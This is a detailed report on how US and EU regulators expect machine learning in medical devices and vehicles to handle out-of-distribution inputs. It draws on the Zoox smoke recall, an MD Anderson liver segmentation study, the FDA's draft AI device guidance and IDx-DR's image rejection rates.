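# Regulatory expectations for out-of-distribution inputs to machine learning in medical devices and vehicles

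## Out-of-distribution inputs and the ways a system can handle them

A machine learning model learns its task from examples, and its test results apply to inputs that resemble those examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the training data, either in kind or in how it was captured. The model usually still returns an answer for such an input, often with high confidence. In medical devices and automated vehicles, a wrong answer can injure someone, and regulators in the United States and the European Union now ask manufacturers, with varying force, how their systems handle OOD inputs.

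The MD Anderson Cancer Center runs a model that outlines the liver on CT scans, which helps doctors measure the organ and plan surgery. The model was trained on 2,840 scans, and in its original evaluation its outlines overlapped almost completely with the reference outlines. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) had three readers judge the model's outlines on routine scans from 400 patients, and thirteen outlines failed. Most often, the model cut off part of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures occurred in patients with multiple cysts or metastases, or a distended stomach. An earlier liver model had failed only on scans that contained stents or abdominal fluid.

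On 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. No cones marked the scene, which *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* (Moriarty, 2026) places in Las Vegas. The car drove into the smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped; a remote operator then guided it backwards. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles. Its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (NHTSA, 2026), describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The filing does not describe the training data, so it is an inference that heavy smoke was scarce in it. Zoox found no similar event in its own fleet, but *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (The Star, 2026) reports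 that NHTSA had documented several robotaxis from different companies driving into active emergency scenes.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

Most models rely on the closed-world assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides the ways this assumption can fail into two types. Here, x is the input and y is its correct label.

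In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the classes and the link from input to label, p(y|x), stay the same. For example, fog changes how a pedestrian looks, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace such shifts to blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers expected, scenes too dangerous or expensive to record for training, and cars that leave the country they were built for. In medicine, image-reconstruction software trained mainly on adult chest scans from one manufacturer's machines may do worse on children's abdomens, on other manufacturers' scanners or around metal implants, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

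An input is semantically novel when it shows something that belongs to none of the classes the model learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a system with no bicycle class. It treats semantic novelty and covariate shift as independent, so one image can show both. Under covariate shift, a correct answer exists and a better model might find it, but a classifier has no correct answer available for a semantically novel input. Yang and colleagues hold that it should make no prediction in that case.

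Drift is a gradual change in the whole stream of inputs after deployment. For example, the average age of a clinic's patients may rise over several years without any single scan looking odd. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists the causes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has in mind, including changes in clinical practice, patient demographics and healthcare infrastructure. The FDA studies OOD detection and data drift monitoring in separate research projects, which seems right, since a method that judges inputs one at a time can miss a slow change in their mix. Checks on the inputs alone could not catch concept shift, which Hodge and colleagues also describe. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct label changes, as might happen when doctors redefine a disease.

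A model can make errors on familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones well. For example, a faint lesion may resemble thousands in the training set and still be ambiguous. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller et al., 2023) separates uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to variability in the data, and only a lack of knowledge points to an OOD input. Bennett and colleagues criticize most medical work on OOD detection for defining its targets by attributes chosen in advance, such as a disease type or an artificial distortion, when clinics need to know whether the model has failed.

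Adversarial inputs are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model fail. Yang and colleagues classify them as covariate shift, which is formally correct, but their origin matters more for safety testing. An attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, sometimes one too slight for a person to notice, whereas natural changes such as fog or a new scanner are not selected to make the model fail. Good test results on one kind of change are therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle the other.

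### Unfamiliar to the model, or outside the approved use

Every authorised medical device has an intended use, which is the medical purpose, patients and conditions for which it is authorised. An automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. Being outside the intended use or the ODD is different from being OOD, which depends on what a dataset happens to contain rather than on limits that people set in a document.

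Hodge and colleagues explain the gap with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign from the handful of training images that show it. Their third example is a sign that the training data covered but that the model did not learn to recognise. They count this sign as OOD with respect to the model. Under the definition used here, failing to recognise it is an ordinary error, because the input resembles the training data.

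The remaining combination is an input that is familiar but not permitted, which a regulator can create by restricting where a system may operate. California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after three of them drove into restricted construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The order did not change the software's inputs on an open stretch of freeway at noon, so they remained familiar even though driving there was no longer permitted.

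| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the approved use** | CT scan of an adult liver with ordinary anatomy | Liver with a greatly enlarged left lobe; rare European road sign |
| **Outside the approved use** | Open California freeway, for a Waymo car after the state's order | Chinese road sign, for a car built for Europe |

Ordinary software can enforce many of the limits in the bottom row without analysing the image, for example by checking a patient's age in the record or a car's position on the map. The bottom-left cell requires such checks, because a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag those cases.

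Inputs in the top-right cell are the hardest to handle. The maker has told users that the device works for this patient or this road, no simple rule excludes the case, and the training data contained nothing like it. For example, a liver clinic can be expected to send a liver model scans of livers with unusual anatomy. The maker can't list these inputs in advance, because any that someone had thought of would probably have been added to the training data. Wider approval puts more inputs in this cell. If a car has no limits on where it may drive, the bottom row is empty and every unfamiliar scene belongs in the top right.

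### What a regulator can ask for

After the Las Vegas fire, Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fire scenes. It then updated the software to detect and respond to smoke better, and told NHTSA that it would keep monitoring performance in the field. These steps correspond to three of the four responses open to a regulator: restricting the scope of use, having the system detect the input and fall back, and monitoring after release. The fourth is to have the system tolerate the input, which here would mean using a model that can cope with smoke.

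Restriction takes the least effort. It narrows the intended use or the ODD until the evidence covers it, which moves risky inputs from the top row of the table to the bottom. Someone or something still has to detect when the system goes outside those limits, which Hodge and colleagues consider difficult in complex surroundings. Restriction also doesn't address unfamiliar inputs that remain within the limits.

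Tolerance, usually called robustness, means that the model gives a good answer despite the shift. For example, *A public generalizable AI tool for automated segmentation* describes software that outlines slabs of brain tissue in photographs. Its median Dice score, a measure of overlap on which 1 is perfect, was 0.985 on 159 held-out photographs from familiar collections and 0.981 on 218 photographs from an OOD collection. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that a model trained on one vendor's images often degrades sharply on another's, and even more on images from handheld devices. A maker can demonstrate robustness only to shifts that someone thought to test, and robustness doesn't help with semantic novelty, where a classifier has no right answer to give.

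The third response needs a detector, a component that scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags those beyond a threshold. The system may then reject the input, which means that it withholds its output and reports that it has done so. The detector is only as useful as the fallback that follows. In a hospital, the fallback can be a referral to a clinician, who outlines the liver by hand. It is harder for a moving vehicle, which may hand control to a person or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a safe stop when it cannot continue. Stopping can also be dangerous. The Zoox filing lists obstruction of first responders, along with a crash, among the risks of the defect.

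Monitoring after release is the response suited to drift, but it comes too late for the first patients or passengers affected. Its alarms can also be hard to interpret. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, distinguishes three things an alarm can mean: a statistically detectable change in the images, a change in something the classifier uses, or a change that makes its results worse. Treating every detectable change as harmful produces needless alarms. However, stable outputs do not prove that the classifier is safe, because a later failure may affect one subgroup of patients.

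### How to measure a detector

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) uses the usual decision rule but reverses the score, so that a high value means the input is familiar. The detector accepts input x if s(x) ≥ τ and flags it if s(x) < τ, where τ is the threshold. With either scoring direction, the detector can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so a miss rate is almost meaningless without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

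Researchers often prefer to compare detection methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Random scoring gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. However, a product on the market runs at one threshold, and AUROC does not measure how the product behaves there.

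FPR95 is closer to practical use but causes more confusion. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector handles 95% of one group of inputs correctly, then reports the error rate on the other group. Becktor and colleagues found that papers on outlier detection differ on which group the 95% refers to, and that they cite one another but switch between the two methods without saying so. If the 95% refers to familiar inputs, as in the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) and in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), FPR95 is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it refers to OOD inputs, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at a miss rate of 5%.

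The size of the difference shows up once the inputs arrive in realistic proportions. Suppose that a device receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and that its detector has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector flags 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and lets 40 through. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which makes 495. Of 555 flags, 60 are right, or about 11%. In general, with p for the share of inputs that are OOD, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

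p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. For half the flags in this example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%. If OOD inputs made up 10% of the stream instead of 1%, 57% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

This detector's FPR95 is 40% under the first convention. A detector with an FPR95 of 40% under the second convention would catch 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and raise 3,960 false alarms, so about 2% of its flags would be right.

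The liver study is a real example, though it tested methods for detecting failed outlines rather than OOD inputs. The best of six methods measured how far five versions of the model disagreed about the liver's surface. It caught all 13 failures among the 400 scans, with an AUROC of 0.97, but it also flagged 12% of the 387 good outlines, about 46 of them, so only roughly 22% of its flags were correct. On 100 scans from other institutions, it caught all five failures, but the same threshold flagged 23% of the good outlines. Thirteen failures are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a detector that misses a fifth of failures in the long run would still catch all 13 about one time in twenty.

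Whether 22% is acceptable depends on the fallback. In the hospital, a person rechecks 59 scans instead of 400, which is well worthwhile if the misses really are that rare. In a vehicle, each false flag could cause a needless stop in traffic.

Hodge and colleagues want manufacturers to write detector requirements as a stated false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, instead of a phrase such as "a robust OOD detector". This is an improvement, but the requirement should also say which group counts as positive and what share of inputs is expected to be OOD. Otherwise, two engineers could read it in opposite ways. Manufacturers can then use these figures in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

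### The legal force of a demand

Regulatory expectations about OOD inputs differ in whether they bind the maker and in whether an authority checks before sale or only after something goes wrong. If a maker breaches binding law, an authority can penalise it or take the product off the market. Non-binding guidance sets out how an agency thinks a maker can satisfy the law; the maker may choose another route but must persuade the agency that it works. A voluntary standard is a technical document from a standards body, such as ISO 14971 on risk management for medical devices. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, describes compliance with FDA-recognised standards as recommended. In the EU, compliance with a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity with an EU law once the Official Journal cites the standard. Authorisation before sale means that the maker needs a regulator's permission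 to market the product. The FDA requires this for many medical devices, under frameworks that the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes took shape around static products with specific indications. Under type approval, the European system for vehicles, an authority approves a representative vehicle or system, and the maker must then build every unit to match. Under self-certification, the American system, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards.

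## The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA's main statement of its expectations for makers of AI-enabled devices is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what a manufacturer should include in a marketing submission (the application for permission to sell a device) and how it should manage the device afterwards. Several of the recommendations are relevant to OOD inputs, although none of them uses that term.

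### Legal standing

FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in its final form. The FDA explains that the word "should" marks a recommendation. Every page of the draft is also marked "Not for Implementation". A manufacturer would still be unwise to ignore the draft, because the FDA based the recommendations partly on its experience of reviewing AI devices, and its reviewers can ask for more information before they decide on a submission.

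Where the draft guidance restates binding law, the FDA generally writes "must" and cites a regulation. Manufacturers must run a quality system, which governs how they validate a design, control changes and correct faults. They must also give users adequate directions for use and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the quality-system and reporting duties are among the general controls, which apply to all devices, with or without AI.

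The guidance has moved slowly. The FDA planned to publish the draft in fiscal year 2024 but missed that deadline, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version only on the B-list, for documents that the agency would publish if resources allowed. On 1 October 2026, the FDA made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). No final version had appeared by early December 2026. The final version could still miss that deadline, since the draft missed its own deadline while on the top-priority list, and MedTech Dive reports that the FDA dropped four other documents that had been on that list.

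### What the FDA calls the problem

The draft includes a sample model card, which is a short summary of a model for its users. In it, the FDA suggests listing known circumstances in which the device's input "will not align" with the data used in development and validation. This is the draft's closest wording to "out-of-distribution," a term it does not use.

The FDA's draft guidance uses "data drift" both for a difference between the development data and the inputs in actual use, and for changes over time in the systems that produce the inputs. This report calls the first covariate shift and the second drift. A device can encounter covariate shift on its first day in a new hospital, before there is any trend to monitor. The draft has no term for semantic novelty, such as a disease that the model was not trained to recognize.

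The draft's recommendations cover much of the same ground as out-of-distribution detection, though without its vocabulary. But the FDA does not ask for a detector's miss rate or false-alarm rate on unfamiliar inputs, so a manufacturer could follow every recommendation in the draft without measuring either.

### Data from several sites

The FDA wants the data to represent the patients and conditions of the intended use. A submission should describe the patients, the subtypes and severity of their disease, the equipment and the imaging protocols, and explain any gaps. Data from a single site are generally not enough, and test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the development data. For example, the FDA says at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate" for clinical validation. It accepts foreign data but may want a higher proportion of US data for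 AI devices, because these devices can be more sensitive to quirks of a dataset.

Testing at new sites can reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing despite looking accurate. If every diseased patient in the training set went through the same scanner, the model may learn to recognise the scanner rather than the disease. Test data with the same flaw would hide the error, because recognising the scanner would still give correct answers. At a hospital where sick and healthy patients share a scanner, this no longer works and the reported accuracy falls.

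Testing at new sites is therefore a direct test of covariate shift, but three sites is a small sample. Suppose that a device fails on a scanner model that one US hospital in ten uses. Three hospitals picked at random would all lack that scanner 73% of the time (0.9³), and the test would miss the failure. Datasets can miss rare anatomy in a similar way. A presentation that occurs in one patient in 2,000 would be missing from about a quarter of datasets with 2,840 scans, the size of the training set for MD Anderson's liver model.

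Good average results can also hide poor performance in a subgroup, so the FDA recommends reporting results by subgroup. The breakdown should generally cover clinical site, equipment (such as the brand of camera), sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease variables. Each subgroup needs only a reasonable number of patients, not enough for a statistically firm result, unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

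The FDA illustrates this with a fictitious device that screens for "Disease X" from a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The manufacturer trained its model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems. The device's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, was 84% overall and between 83.6% and 85.4% on each of four ECG machines. These figures are fairly precise because each machine was used for more than 5,800 patients. But only 0.3% of the sample, or about 75 people, were Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. At the study's disease rate of 20%, about 15 of them would have Disease X, and missing one more of these cases would lower the group's sensitivity by almost seven percentage points.

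The imaginary manufacturer has test results for only four ECG machines, so it names only those four as compatible.

The sample model card in the FDA's draft guidance is less careful about pacemakers. The study excluded patients who had one, but the indications for use cover anyone over 22 with a recording from a compatible machine. The approved use therefore includes patients with pacemakers, even though the study did not test how the model handles their recordings. If the training data also lacked such patients, their recordings are unfamiliar to the model but permitted, which is the hardest case to handle. The card does list the exclusion, so an attentive cardiologist could find it. It would have been better to write the exclusion into the indications, or to have the software check for a pacemaker and reject the recording.

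### Foreseeable changes in the input

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers assess a model's robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" and in conditions of use, as appropriate to the risk. It does not list the changes, prescribe a test or set a pass mark, though an appendix gives some examples for image classifiers, which may react to shifted or rotated images, changes in lighting or random noise. The FDA thinks this could be common in software that relies on an ordinary smartphone camera, such as a skin lesion analyser.

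A new scanner model and a blurred photograph are both foreseeable. It is much harder to say whether a manufacturer should have foreseen an enlarged left liver lobe, the most common setting for failures at MD Anderson. Hepatologists know the condition well, but an engineer writing a test plan might not think of it. The draft gives no guidance on whose foresight counts. For changes that nobody foresaw, a manufacturer would need a detector or a clinician who notices the problem.

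The FDA comes closest to recommending an out-of-distribution detector in its section on cybersecurity. Attackers can craft inputs to deceive a model, and the FDA suggests countering them with "strict input verification checks" to ensure that data conform to expected patterns. Such a check might also catch some unusual inputs that nobody crafted to deceive the model, but a manufacturer would design and test it against attacks.

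### Quality filters that flatter the model

Many devices check the quality of an input before they analyse it. The software in the ECG example rejects a recording that fails its checks and shows an error message. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe any quality-control criteria or algorithms for the input data, including those from third parties, and explain how the quality measures fit the intended use. This recommendation applies only to existing checks, so a manufacturer can follow it without adding any.

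A quality filter also differs from an OOD detector. It can pass a sharp scan of a very unusual liver and reject a slightly blurred scan of an ordinary one. But both withhold the model's answer for some patients, which affects how accurate the device appears.

In Appendix C of the draft, the FDA warns that images a filter rejects as low quality may be the difficult ones. It gives the example of two hypothetical devices that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease from phone photographs, but device A has a stricter filter than device B. Device A's reported accuracy may then be higher only because its filter removed the difficult cases from its test. The autonomous eye-screening device described in the next section also rejects images, so the warning applies to products already on the market.

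The FDA gives no numbers, but the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that 200 patients with the disease use each device.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected by the filter | 40 | 10 |
| Analysed by the model | 160 | 190 |
| Detected | 152 | 171 |
| Sensitivity among analysed patients | 95% | 90% |
| Sensitivity if every rejected case counts as a miss | 76% | 85.5% |

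Device A's sensitivity is five percentage points higher by the usual measure, but 9.5 points lower if every rejected case counts as a miss. If a filter rejects a share r of the diseased patients and the model has sensitivity s on the rest, the worst-case sensitivity is s(1 − r). For device A, this is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

The FDA recommends this worst-case calculation, a report of how many cases the filter rejected, and an analysis of those cases to check that they were not simply hard. This is good advice for OOD detectors too, because a manufacturer could raise the reported accuracy of almost any model by having a detector reject more inputs, and readers could not tell from the accuracy figure alone.

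The worst case probably underrates device A, because a rejected patient may still see a doctor. The comparison then depends on how well this fallback works. Suppose device A rejects the same 10 patients as device B and 30 more. In device B, the shared model analysed those 30 and detected disease in 171 − 152 = 19 of them. Device A therefore leads to more detected disease only if the fallback finds more than 19 of the 30, or about 63%. A dermatologist who sees the patients within a week might well do so. If rejected patients get an error message and go home, device B is clearly better.

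The FDA cites the seventh of the international guiding principles on good machine learning practice, which it helped to develop. Under this principle, when a human is involved, developers should assess the performance of the "Human-AI team" as well as that of the model alone. For devices that help doctors read medical images, manufacturers usually do this with a reader study, which compares doctors' results with and without the device. If the study included unfamiliar scans and cases that the model rejects, it could show whether doctors notice the model's errors on the former and do better on the latter, but the FDA does not specifically recommend including them.

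### Warnings on the label

The FDA recommends that the labelling describe all known limitations of the device and its model, even those too minor for a formal warning. The labelling should also list compatible machines and acceptable ways of acquiring images. A hospital can use that list to rule out some covariate shift before it installs the software.

The FDA gives the example of a training set that contained only a few patients with a rare presentation of a disease. The agency suggests that users may benefit from knowing about this limitation when the model proposes the rare presentation as its diagnosis. The case where the model does not propose it worries me more as a clinical problem than as a labelling one.

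A model trained on few patients with a rare presentation is more likely to miss it and return a common diagnosis, and the doctor would see no reminder of this limitation on the screen.

The draft's labelling recommendations have firmer legal backing than most of its others, because regulations already require adequate directions for use. The FDA presents information about the model and its training data as one way to meet this requirement, so how much a label must legally contain is debatable. The FDA also cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

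### Monitoring after release

The FDA acknowledges that testing before sale may not fully control the risks of an AI device, because the device's environment can change. It therefore describes what a good monitoring plan may contain. The manufacturer would track the model's performance and the possible causes of a decline, including "shifts in input data", changes in patients or disease prevalence, corrupted data and changes in how people use the device. The plan would also cover how to deploy corrections and inform users.

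A manufacturer's route to market determines whether it has to submit such a plan. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The review compares the two devices and generally does not examine the manufacturer's quality system, which includes monitoring. The FDA therefore generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) unless certain circumstances apply or the plan is already a special control, meaning a requirement that the FDA has attached to that type of device.

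The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA may decide that the risks of a new type require a monitoring plan and make the plan a special control, which then applies to later devices of the same type. High-risk devices go through premarket approval (PMA), and the FDA can make a monitoring plan a condition of approval.

As a result, whether the FDA demands a plan depends heavily on what it decided about earlier devices of the same type. Those decisions are a poor guide to how often a model will receive unfamiliar inputs. An AI device can even be substantially equivalent to an older device without AI, which would have had no trained model to monitor, provided that the new device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

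Any manufacturer may include a monitoring plan, and the FDA recommends one for those that rely on monitoring to control a risk. Without a plan, the manufacturer must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but somebody must first notice that the device was at fault. The FDA points out that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated, or when the device makes a prediction that a different doctor follows up later.

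The fictitious ECG device has a fairly thorough monitoring plan. Each new hospital first collects data for a month so that the manufacturer can measure performance there before the hospital uses the device for all patients. The software then recalculates its performance every six months and e-mails the hospital and the manufacturer if the result is out of range. The first step would catch many cases of covariate shift at a new site. The second is slow, since a problem could last for months before the next calculation. It also depends on knowing which patients had Disease X, and patients with a negative result may never have the heart scan that would confirm or rule it out. Monitoring the inputs would be quicker and would not require a diagnosis, but it could not show whether the model's answers had become worse.

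### Retraining on newly met inputs

Once monitoring has revealed a new kind of input, the manufacturer may want to retrain the model on examples of it. The FDA generally requires a further submission for device changes that could affect safety, which takes time. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes in advance which modifications it intends to make and how it will assess them. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

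Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA announced its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, though the Congressional Research Service dates it to August 2025. The guidance is non-binding, but the limits of an authorised plan are binding because only changes consistent with the plan are exempt from a new submission.

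Suppose hospitals start buying a new CT scanner. A manufacturer whose plan covers new scanners could collect scans from it, have radiologists outline the livers, retrain the model and test it on both old and new scanners. If the results met the criteria in the plan, the manufacturer could release the update. The new scans would then no longer be OOD. This works well when the type of change is easy to predict, even if the details are not yet known. An unexpected type of failure may fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

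### Open questions about monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to evaluate the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, note that the agency wanted current, practical methods and included generative AI in the request. The American Hospital Association responded on the closing date, 1 December, on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Hospitals have a large stake in how these devices are monitored because they hold most of the images and diagnoses that monitoring would need.

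A request for comment imposes no duties on manufacturers, but it may lead to firmer rules. The FDA's powers are also under review. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress told the agency to report, within 90 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations passing, on any changes in the law it needs to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. The discussion paper on generative devices that the FDA (2026) issued in August also covers monitoring.

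### Objections from industry

The comment period for the draft guidance closed in April 2025 with 48 submissions, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. The two main associations of device manufacturers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, urged the FDA to align the draft with its other guidance on AI devices. RAPS reports that industry wanted a more tailored approach because the draft concentrates on complex AI and does not address simpler systems. Some commenters asked whether the guidance should cover only advanced types of AI. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two major trade associations found the draft at least somewhat redundant. AMIA (2025), which represents medical informatics specialists, was more favourable. It commended the FDA's comprehensive approach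 and stressed the importance of performance monitoring.

The complaint about redundancy is partly fair, since the FDA repeatedly refers readers to its earlier guidance on software, human factors and cybersecurity. The complaint about simple systems has some merit with regard to paperwork, since a full account of training methods may add little to the review of a small model with five inputs. But simple models can also fail on OOD inputs. A risk formula fitted to adults will return a number for a child, with no sign that the number is meaningless. If the FDA limits the final guidance to advanced AI, it should keep the recommendations on representative data, input checks and known limitations for simpler devices.

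## An autonomous eye-screening device that rejects images

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for this damage and rejects photographs that fail its quality check. In April 2018 it became the first device in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

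### How many patients get no result

IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 228 of 875 patients (26.1%) at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Staff could not photograph another 92 (10.5%), so only 555 patients (63.4%) got a result. These figures, collected in 2020 and 2021, come from *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026). To imitate a busy clinic, the researchers did not let staff retake rejected photographs or widen pupils with eye drops. Either step would probably have produced more results.

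Small pupils were a large part of the problem. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm got a result. Pupils shrink with age, and patients who got no result averaged 61 years old, compared with 46 for those who got one. The operator's practice also mattered. One medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days.

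Staff also failed to photograph 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, so some of the patients who most needed a result were among the least likely to get one. Hunfeld and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so age or small pupils may explain part of this failure rate.

Other recently reported ungradable rates vary widely. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports that Google's system classified 20.9% of 4,537 patients as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for expert graders. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that only 4 of 1,996 photographs were ungradable in a test of EyeArt, a competing product.

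A low rejection rate can mean that the photographs are good or that the quality check is too lenient. At a community health centre in Moga, India, a third system accepted 99.5% of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of those eyes ungradable, but the system rejected only 8% of the 50, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025). It accepted all 21 of the ungradable eyes that had a cataract, a clouding of the lens. By contrast, the quality check tested in *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) accepted 93% of usable photographs and rejected 91% of unusable ones.

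Many studies leave ungradable images out of their results, which hides the problem. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) reports that a review of screening in poorer countries found about 31 such studies. The FDA's draft guidance warns that such filtering can inflate accuracy.

### From photograph to referral

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure clinics followed in the trial behind the FDA's decision.

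1. A staff member takes two colour photographs of each eye. One centres on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. The operator submits the four photographs, and a quality algorithm checks them within seconds. It has separate detectors for the visible area of retina, focus, colour balance and exposure.
3. If the photographs fail, the software tells the operator whether the fault lies in the field of view or the image quality. The operator can make three attempts. After that, eye drops widen the patient's pupils and the operator can make three more.
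4. If the photographs pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and combines them into one result. The clinic sees an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months, as Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports.
5. If the last attempt fails, the software reports insufficient quality and gives no verdict on the disease.

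Under the device's label, a clinic should immediately retest or refer any patient who gets no result, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. A patient whose photographs are rejected even with widened pupils may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy, and should see an eye care provider.

This is a sensible fallback, but it works only if the patient reaches the eye clinic. In a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those from eye clinics. The follow-up appointment rate was 58% in primary care and 80% in eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*.

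### The trial behind the authorisation

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care sites between January and July 2017. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial. None of the participants had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the operators had never photographed eyes before their four hours of training. Partway through, the researchers began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to include enough cases of disease.

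For the reference diagnosis, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each retina. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the device's output. The target condition was more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema).

Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no reference grade. The device rejected the images of 33 of the other 852 and gave a result for 819, or 96.1%. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and about 24% needed eye drops. The device detected 173 of 198 people with the target condition, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. After a statistical correction for the change in recruitment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%.

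These accuracy figures exclude the 33 patients whose images the device rejected, ten of whom had the target condition. The published counts are enough to recalculate the figures with those patients included.

| What happens to the 33 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| All go home without follow-up | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| All go to an eye doctor | 88.0% | 86.3% |

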